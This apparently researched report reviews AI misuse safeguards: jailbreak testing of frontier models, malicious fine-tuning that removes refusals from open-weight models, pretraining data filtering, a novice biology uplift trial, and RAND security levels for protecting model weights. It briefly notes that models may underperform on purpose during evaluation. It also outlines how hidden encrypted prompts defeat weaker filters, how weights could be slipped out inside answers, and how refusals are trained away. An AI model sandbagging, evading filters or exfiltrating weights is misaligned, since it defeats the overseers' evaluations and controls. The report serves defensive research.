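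The institute argues that even a temporary delay is useful. Building a model with a given ability gets cheaper over time, so a dangerous ability that only the best-defended models have today will later appear in models without safeguards. Governments and others can use the time before that happens, which some researchers call an adaptation buffer, to prepare. The institute estimated that models with downloadable weights trail closed models by four to eight months. Strong safeguards on the leading models can therefore delay wide access to a new ability by roughly that long, which is short compared with the time most governments need to change a law.

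### Automated attackers and cash prizes

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI measures resistance to jailbreaks by number of attempts. It tested the model alone, without the filters it has in public use. In one test, attacking models such as GPT-Red wrote a fixed set of prompts, half of which came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. In a second test, attackers adapted over several turns of conversation. Under the worst-case scoring rule, Astra passed a budget of *n* attempts only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them.

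OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's advantage. OpenAI warns in the card that attackers designed the fixed prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them.

SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks, also examined two versions of Astra with safeguards, including how they refused requests. These results can't be placed on the same scale as the British ones because it is hard to convert between attempts by a program and hours by an expert.

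A prize gives another kind of estimate. In April 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get GPT-5.5 to answer five biological questions without triggering its moderation, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The offer covered one desktop product, and testing was to run for three months. If capable people try for the prize and nobody wins it, finding such a jailbreak probably takes more than $25,000 worth of effort. But the company chooses who may enter, and someone who wants to use a jailbreak has no reason to report it.

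### Harmful requests a weaker filter can't see

Filters are normally much smaller than the models they guard, because a filter as large as the model would cost as much to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that this difference in size can leave a gap that no amount of training closes. Their co-author Shafi Goldwasser had defined semantic security with Micali four decades earlier.

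The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make and slow to solve. The solver starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. More machines don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker knows the two primes whose product is *n*, and can take a shortcut. With *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver has to work through

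4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

The maker computes (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the maker can compute the answer directly as 2⁴ = 16. If *n* has hundreds of digits and *t* is a billion, the solver needs a billion steps, while the maker needs a few thousand.

In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key. The attacker then generates innocent-looking text, using the puzzle and the ciphertext in place of the random choices that a text generator would normally make. A model that has time to solve the puzzle can recover the request and obey it, but a filter without that time can't distinguish the text from harmless text. If it could, it would extract information about the puzzle's answer too quickly, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is slow to solve. Goldwasser and Micali used this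 kind of reduction for encryption.

The theorem holds only if time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The filter must also be much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. Harmless prompts must vary enough to hide a message, and the filter must let nearly all of them through, since it could otherwise catch every harmful prompt by blocking everything. Most importantly, the theorem shows only that *some* model defeats every such filter. The researchers designed the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey the result, and they concede that this behaviour is contrived.

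They defend the result by pointing out that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. People had regarded one flaw in programs on the Ethereum network as a theoretical curiosity until a thief used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. This is a fair warning, but one example doesn't show how often such flaws matter. The UK AI Security Institute describes a more ordinary form of the same problem, in which a strong model understands something that a weaker monitor can't.

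Ball and colleagues also proved a result about output filters that holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognize, as it might be in a long business plan with a hidden purpose. A program that can easily recognize a harmful answer can block it, and plain instructions for a known weapon may often be easy to recognize.

Under these theorems, developers can still use a filter as powerful as the model, check outputs for recognizable harm, train the model itself to refuse, or look inside the model. The theorem about prompts rules out a general guarantee for filters that see only the text, but a small filter could work well on a particular model. The theorem doesn't cover the probe in Anthropic's newer system, because the probe looks inside the model, but that doesn't guarantee the probe will succeed.

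### Layers that fail together

The layers of defence around GPT-6 Astra include the model's own refusals, filters that watch conversations, and later checks that can lead to a ban. The chance that an attack gets past two layers is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Multiplying the two layers' separate miss rates gives the same answer only if the layers fail independently.

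Suppose each of two filters misses 2% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.04%, or one attack in 2,500. Now suppose that 1% of attacks are of a new kind that neither filter recognizes, and that each filter independently misses about 1.01% of the rest. Each still misses 2% overall, so testing the filters separately would not reveal the difference. But together they now miss every attack of the new kind and about 0.01% of the others, for a total of 1.01%, or one in 99. That is about 25 times the rate found by multiplying their individual miss rates, and an attacker who has discovered the new kind gets through every time.

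A tester can avoid the mistake by measuring the second layer on the attacks that passed the first. Sharma and colleagues tested their layers together on a sample of prompts from the bounty. The attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model trained to refuse, 2% when an input filter was added, and 0.5% when an output filter was added too. The output filter therefore missed a quarter of the attacks that got past the other layers. The test used fixed prompts, so a live attacker who adapted to the defence might do better.

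Layers that work in different ways fail together less often. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores correlated less with a separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a filter also stopped more attacks than combining two filters, even though all of them were trained on similar examples.

Bans limit how many failed attempts an attacker can make from one account. If a company closed each account after 100 blocked requests, someone whose 198,000 attempts were nearly all blocked would need about 2,000 accounts. This makes a jailbreak much harder to find, but it does little against someone who already has one that works, because their requests aren't blocked.

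## Testing what a model could do in the worst hands

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) can avoid bans and outside filters and train the model further. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could do the same. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to estimate how dangerous the model could become after others change it.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

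In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models. It had tested the stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, on long questions about creating a biological threat, where human experts score about 20%. The version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do well at biology scored above the experts.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Let *S*(*m*) be the score a model reaches when someone uses method *m*. Testers who try a set *T* of methods measure

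max over *m* ∈ *T* of *S*(*m*)

As with attacks on image classifiers, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because an attacker may know a better method. Researchers call the distance between this result and the model's true maximum the elicitation gap. The bound holds only if the test is sound. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that an early version of one biology test overstated what models could do.

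Testers try to close the gap by adding what an attacker could add:

- a version of the model that doesn't refuse
- tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running programs
- repeated attempts at the same task
- prompts written by experts, and software that divides up a task or picks the best of several proposed actions
- further training on the dangerous subject

Repetition helps most when the attacker can tell which attempt worked. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles given 367 attempts at each. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program could make that many attempts unnoticed, although on a live system they would probably attract attention. In biology, discovering that an answer is wrong might take weeks in a laboratory. When OpenAI had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and kept the most common answer, its scores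 didn't improve.

Testers also examine closed models in several versions. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers had one version without biological safeguards and others with some or all of them. They left refused questions out of the scores so that refusals couldn't hide ability. With the outside filters off, an early version scored about 61% on a virology test, compared with 21.6% for experts. On a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the versions with full safeguards refused every request, but the early version without filters refused only 2.1%, a weakness that testing only the finished product would have missed. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

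Further training can reveal abilities that prompting misses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning revealed such abilities. Another reason to test with training is that a model may underperform on purpose.

### Malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used malicious fine-tuning, in which testers train a model to be as dangerous as they can make it and then measure the result. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually estimated potential harm by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI team objected that a determined attacker would change the model before using it.

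The hypothetical attacker had technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a model like it from scratch.

The team used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability stayed about the same. The team then trained separate copies for biology and hacking. The biology copy practised answering questions with a web browser. It trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team gave it extra practice with procedures into which another model had inserted errors. The hacking copy practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The team blocked websites that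 contained solutions.

The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. For biology, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. They also compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which they didn't fine-tune. The table combines the team's biology results with expert baselines from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

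| Biology test | What it covers | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss compared with experts | Tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point higher |
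| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

SecureBio ran four more biology tests, and on average the tuned model did about as well as o3. It scored 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The extra training made little difference to hacking. The tuned copy scored three points below o3 on the professional-level challenges, and no model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach, and practice at hacking didn't fix them.

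### The decision to release

Under OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests of tuned gpt-oss and concluded that the tuned model was also below High, in both biology and hacking. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

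Wallace and colleagues also argued that the release would add little risk, because on most biology tests some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. They hadn't fine-tuned the other models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those already were, which strengthens the argument. But a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little risk, so they recommended judging the absolute risk as well.

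That judgement depends on where the High threshold lies. METR, which reviewed the study's methods before the release, notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. ProtocolQA was the exception, so a model's score on it seemed especially important for whether OpenAI would classify the model as High. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it weighs all the evidence together, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it didn't share. Outsiders can therefore see that tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but can't check whether o3 was below High.

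OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented, but thought OpenAI had only partly addressed its request for clear criteria. OpenAI had limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and final papers, but it says its conclusions didn't change.

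### A richer attacker and later tools

The study does not cover attackers with more resources than it assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version without paying for the training.

A richer attacker could also train the model on material OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had roughly halved the text gpt-oss saw from several biology datasets. This didn't noticeably lower its biology scores compared with o4-mini, a similar model that had seen the full amount, so restoring the text might not raise them much. But the comparison is little evidence about the effect of restoring documents that OpenAI had removed completely. Wallace and colleagues add that better supporting software could raise the scores, and that their hacking data contained no examples of previously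 unknown flaws in real software.

Better tools may matter more than a bigger budget, because nobody can recall published weights. A copy downloaded in 2025 will still work in 2035, when its owner can use whatever training methods exist. A message encrypted with DES in 1980 was similarly exposed to later machines. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a company hosting a closed model can fix it for every user, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. It concludes that developers have to set the safety margin for open-weight models differently.

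AI agents may also replace some of the skill that Wallace and colleagues assumed. A 2026 forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that if an agent can do the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, the remaining obstacle is mostly cost.

Few developers followed OpenAI's example. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

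Some outsiders have tested open-weight models themselves. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra reports that her team tested several and found them comparable in ability to leading models. She says removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", which agrees with OpenAI's experience. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends malicious fine-tuning to assess the worst case, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to estimate that case rigorously.

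### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model to refuse usually leaves its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried instead to stop models from learning dangerous biology.

The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. A program searched every document for words from a list of biological terms, and a small language model then judged the documents that contained at least two. The two stages together used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8–9% of the total. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

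To avoid using dangerous material, the researchers tested the models on harmless questions about related biology. A model could score 46% on the standard multiple-choice questions by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a test in which the model never saw the choices side by side.

The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered one and about as well on other subjects. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biology papers of the kind the filter was meant to remove. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, covering about 300 million tokens in total. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Some had also failed after fine-tuning on ordinary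 Wikipedia text, which did not weaken the filtered models.

Still, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a run costs about $100, and the attacker in OpenAI's study could afford thousands of them. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Extra steps raise the attacker's costs much more slowly than extra key bits do.

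The researchers expect that finding good training text would be a larger obstacle. The harmless documents and questions they used had cost their original creators more than $200,000. That expense might stop a lone attacker but not one with a seven-figure budget. They also note that nobody knows how much data an attacker would need.

The defence also failed when the prompt included a passage containing the missing knowledge, because filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, prevented this. But combining fine-tuning with such passages defeated every defence the researchers had tried. They note that an attacker who can already find the right passage may get little extra help from the model.

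The experiment also used small models without chat training. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 10,000 steps covers only the attacks they ran, and they warn that stronger ones might get more out of the models. Filtering seems less suited to removing general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which don't depend on precise facts.

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models*, a report on protein models, which are specialized biological systems that developers usually release with open weights. The report concludes that filtering the pretraining data removed the targeted ability while mostly sparing others, but that the protection didn't necessarily last through fine-tuning. Some developers have cited filtering as a reason that publishing weights is safe. This result suggests that they should attack each new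 type of model before relying on that argument.

### A trial with 153 novices

None of these tests shows whether a person can carry out a model's advice in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used in the tasks was a kind that carries genes into cells. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, had access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their companies' safety filters.

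The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) succeeded, which is not a statistically significant difference. On cell growing alone, the success rate was 68.8% with models and 55.3% without. That gap could plausibly be due to chance, although it was significant among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

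The models may still have helped people in the trial. Hong's team had expected success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

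The participants may not have got the most out of the models. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

OpenAI defined its High threshold in biology by how much a model helps novices, and this trial matches that definition more closely than a written test does. The participants could also use o3, the model OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with. Their results are consistent with OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High, but the trial was too small to confirm it. The trial also can't show how much the stronger models of 2026 would help novices.

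The trial and the gpt-oss study differ in what they try to estimate. For a person *u* using a model by method *m*, let *G*(*u*, *m*) be the increase in that person's chance of success. Hong and colleagues estimated the average of *G* over novices who used the models in their own way. A worst-case assessment needs

max over *u* and *m* of *G*(*u*, *m*)

A model's average effect across users can be tiny even when its largest effect on any one user is large. Suppose a model lets one novice in 100 do something they couldn't do without it and doesn't help the rest. A random group of 77 novices would have a 46% chance of including no such person, and if it did include one, the single extra success would look like luck. But someone planning a defence against biological weapons would care about that person. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst case.

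Malicious fine-tuning searches for the best method *m* but doesn't measure *G*, because it scores the model's answers and not what a person does with them. Guerra points out that getting information is one small step towards an attack, since the attacker must still obtain materials and make, test and release the agent. A high score can therefore exaggerate the danger, just as a trial with inexperienced users can understate it. To measure the worst case directly, researchers would have to give a maliciously fine-tuned model to capable people and let them practise for months, which could teach those people the skills the researchers were worried about.

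## Protecting model weights from state intelligence services

A developer that keeps its weights private can still lose them to a thief. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's computers, so they don't affect a copy running somewhere else. The thief can also train away the model's refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why model weights are worth stealing. They contain the result of training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would be much cheaper. RAND estimates a cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy at least 200 million tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND considers this harder to keep secret and thinks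 a thief might work it out from the weights. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

Model weights are awkward to keep secret because training a new model doesn't make the old one less useful to whoever stole it. The owner of a 128-bit cipher key, by contrast, can replace it after a theft. Guillot's rule was to keep secret whatever would be easiest to change after a leak, and weights don't fit that rule at all. Their size does help the defender, because weights can take up terabytes, compared with 16 bytes for the key, and a file that large takes time to copy.

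### Five classes of attacker

RAND listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal model weights. They range from guessing passwords to bribing employees, tampering with equipment and using soldiers to seize the building. RAND included most of them because it found a real case, and a few because most of the experts who commented thought they were new but likely, or because several experts said they had happened in secret.

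The researchers interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at leading AI companies, six in government national-security jobs and six in the information-security industry. They asked the experts to rate each attack from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company. The experts then commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most gave opinions on only a minority of the attacks, so the final scores are rough summaries of opinion.

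The ratings covered five classes of attacker, which RAND calls operational capacities, or OC1 to OC5.

| Class | Examples | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and servers |
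| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the organization |
| OC4 | Many intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | 1 year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

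The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same classes to study the theft of research ideas. Ideas are harder to protect than weights because an employee can reveal an idea in conversation.

The budgets understate what a state can do. An OC4 operation has about $100,000 per person for the year, which might barely cover salaries, but the state already owns the tools and listening posts. RAND therefore warns against judging security by the market price of an attack. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an agency that already has one can use it again for much less.

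Each class has a matching security level, so Security Level 3 (SL3) corresponds to OC3. RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" attackers in the matching class, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. The number of independent layers of protection rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the levels rose. They also rated weak attackers more consistently than strong ones. One would expect this if much of the evidence about state attacks is secret, but the disagreement makes the scheme least reliable for the attackers SL5 is designed to stop. Still, the ratings helped identify attacks that a company planning only for criminals might not have considered. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible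 for at least one of the top two.

### What Security Level 5 requires

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. In 2025, the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of engineers and security strategists, began working to change that. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is its first draft of detailed requirements. OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA contributed, though the draft says that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. A version updated in June has 43 controls, which focus on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

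The standard describes a private network with no connection to any outside network. The network contains smaller areas called weight enclaves, which hold the machines that train or run the protected models. Researchers can write and test code on the wider network, but only tested and digitally signed programs may run in an enclave. The table lists the main measures alongside the attacks they are meant to stop.

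| Attack | Measure | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Using zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker) from outside | No outside connections, and little software near the weights | The attacker has no direct route in and less code to exploit |
| Stealing a poorly protected copy | Systems that use the weights stay inside enclaves, each in one facility | There are fewer places to steal from |
| Sending the weights out from a hijacked machine | A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave | Copying the file takes too long |
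| Picking up radio signals or power fluctuations from the equipment | Shielded rooms and racks, separate power conditioning, no wireless devices | Less of the signal escapes |
| Exploiting a hidden weakness in an encryption product | Two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other | The attacker has to defeat both |
| Bribing, blackmailing or planting an employee | Vetting, monitoring, and two authorized people for sensitive work | One recruit isn't enough |
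| Opening or probing a chip | Chips that decrypt the weights internally and resist tampering | Stolen or intercepted data stays encrypted |
| Tampering with equipment before delivery | Checks on suppliers, physical inspection and testing | Altered parts are more likely to be found |

The data limit turns the size of the weights into a protection. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and an enclave can send out only 10 kilobytes per second. At about 4 bytes per token, the model could still produce 2,500 tokens of text per second. A thief who controlled every machine in the enclave and used the whole connection would need

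2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁴ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 6.3 years

If the thief could compress the file to a quarter of its size, the time needed would fall to about 19 months. Blocking all legitimate answers for that long would attract attention, so a careful thief would have to go more slowly.

A popular public service would need a much higher limit. At 10 million tokens per second through a single boundary, the same 2 terabytes could leave in about 14 hours. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits, which some thought were extremely useful and placed little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

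Some of the required equipment isn't available yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area of the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, so the chips can't protect the weights on their own. The threat models for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, so the standard tells AI companies to start talking to them early.

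### Defending against unknown techniques

The standard assumes attackers with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". IBM and the NSA had that kind of lead in codebreaking when they kept differential cryptanalysis secret. A designer can't write a detection rule for a technique nobody outside an intelligence agency has seen. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years, so a lack of alarms is weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

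The alternative is to remove whatever an attack would need to use. In the minimax formula, *A* is the set of attacks open to the attacker. Disconnecting a cable, deleting a program or banning wireless devices removes every attack that depends on them from *A*, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is every part of a system that an attacker can reach, and Dowd regarded finding a particular bug there as a detail.

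Data can enter or leave a network that has no outside cables. Around 2009, the Stuxnet program, probably carried on a USB drive, reached the computers at Iran's Natanz uranium-enrichment plant, which had no internet connection. People, replacement parts and electromagnetic signals also cross the boundary, and the standard has to restrict each separately.

Training data also has to come in from outside, and here the standard relies on detection. Programs, and sometimes people, check the data in a separate staging area for material designed to corrupt a model or take control of it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available methods can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker. The defences that failed in Nasr and colleagues' tests support that judgement. This part of the design therefore depends on a research breakthrough that may never happen.

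### A data centre for running finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies the same approach to the narrower task of securing data centers that would run trained models but not train them. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The design divides the system into parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A typical data diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with nothing at the sensor's end that can send light back. Software can't reverse it, so even an attacker with complete control of the computers on both sides can't send data the wrong way through it.

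A one-way link into a data centre prevents attacks that depend on getting replies through that link. Bleichenbacher's attack on encrypted web connections, for example, worked by sending a server altered messages and learning from each reply. The link can still carry a malicious file into the data centre. A model that answers questions also needs a way to send its answers out, so designers have to add a second link in the other direction and control it strictly. An attacker could still try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, which is one reason to limit the volume of answers as well.

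RAND's design also uses formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component behaves as its specification says. Testing can only show that the component worked on the inputs tried. Proofs take a lot of labor, however. The one for seL4, a small operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code, took around 20 person-years. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a leading AI company's software can have billions of lines. At seL4's rate, one billion lines would take about 2.3 million person-years, so designers who want proofs have to keep the critical components small. As with the proofs for TLS, side channels remain a risk unless the specification covers them.

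In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation on securing an AI data centre against a state, Comer and Young (2026) removed unnecessary steps and features before choosing any controls. Their design had fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries, very few people on site and a service that could tolerate delays. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited potential.

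RAND says that such facilities can be built today with proven technology. Its 2024 conclusion seems to conflict with this because it applied to ordinary commercial use, in which customers expect a model to be available online at all times. The 2026 design gives up much of that convenience. RAND also recommends that others now begin detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is based on the record of the individual technologies, not on attempts to break into a finished facility.

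### What developers have promised

In 2025, AI companies promised security far below SL5. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework set a target of SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, objects that SL2 protects against opportunistic professional hackers but not against criminal syndicates or insiders.

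Nevo also criticizes the framework OpenAI published in April 2025 because, in his reading, it committed the company to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

In early 2025, Anthropic's policy set a security standard for models that might help people make biological weapons. The standard was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state hackers using untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that such a model wouldn't add much to what these attackers could already do. In May 2025, about a week before releasing its first model under the standard, the company also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The attackers still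 covered roughly matched RAND's OC3 category, minus the most dangerous insiders. Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026.

There is a reasonable case for matching security to the harm a thief could do. A state with its own weapons laboratories may gain little from a model that mainly helps novices. The argument is much weaker for models that can speed up AI research, because a state with enough computing power could use one to build better models. The argument also holds only if the state keeps the stolen weights to itself.

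Nevo gives two reasons why companies spend too little on security. They bear only part of the damage from a theft, and a company that spends heavily will fall behind competitors that don't. Even basic measures have sometimes been missing. SL2 requires companies to keep weights on servers and off personal devices, but Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force, said in her talk *Security* that researchers' laptops sometimes still held them.

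### Is SL5 achievable?

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought that SL3 measures would stop any attacker. The pessimists' case is strongest for weights in daily use, because a model has to be decrypted somewhere to run, and a public service has to accept text from strangers and send large amounts of text back.

Thiergart and colleagues respond by planning mainly for internal use. They expect that a company whose models are close to automating AI research would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The company could then keep that model off the internet. But if it also offered the same model to the public from a less secure data centre, an attacker would steal that copy instead. SL5 therefore requires a company to keep its most valuable model away from most customers,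 or to serve them under restrictions like those in RAND's 2026 design. A company that depends on sales to the public may be unwilling to do either.

Another objection is that these rules would make research too slow. The standard bans interactive coding inside enclaves, so researchers can't test a change directly on a protected model. Data transfers above the limit have to be made on encrypted physical drives, which, according to the draft, could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

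The standard's main concession to researchers is the wider network outside the enclaves, where people and AI systems can run experiments quickly in confined environments. Its supporters also argue for preparing SL5 now and activating it only when a model requires it. The task force wants companies to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Nevo argues that this preparation doesn't in itself slow AI development. This seems right for research into better locks and chips, although it takes engineers away from other work. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research on the current path, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

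Companies may also be unable to reach SL5 without a government's help. They can interview job applicants and check references, but they can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the closest a private company can feasibly get to a government clearance, and leave open whether it is good enough. Nevo wants the US government to develop screening procedures, have its intelligence agencies test the companies' defences by attacking them, and build secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

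Part of the work doesn't have to wait, because private firms and universities can clearly develop much of the technology, though vetting and counterintelligence are harder to replace. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked possible projects by importance. Hardware that protects weights while a model runs came fourth, public-private partnerships sixth, a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth, and formal verification ninth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

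Government help also has a drawback, because few companies can design security that protects them from their own government. RAND's scores mostly assume that a foreign state is trying to steal weights secretly, but a company's own government can use its legal powers, police or army. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against domestic targets.

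## Treating the AI system itself as a possible adversary

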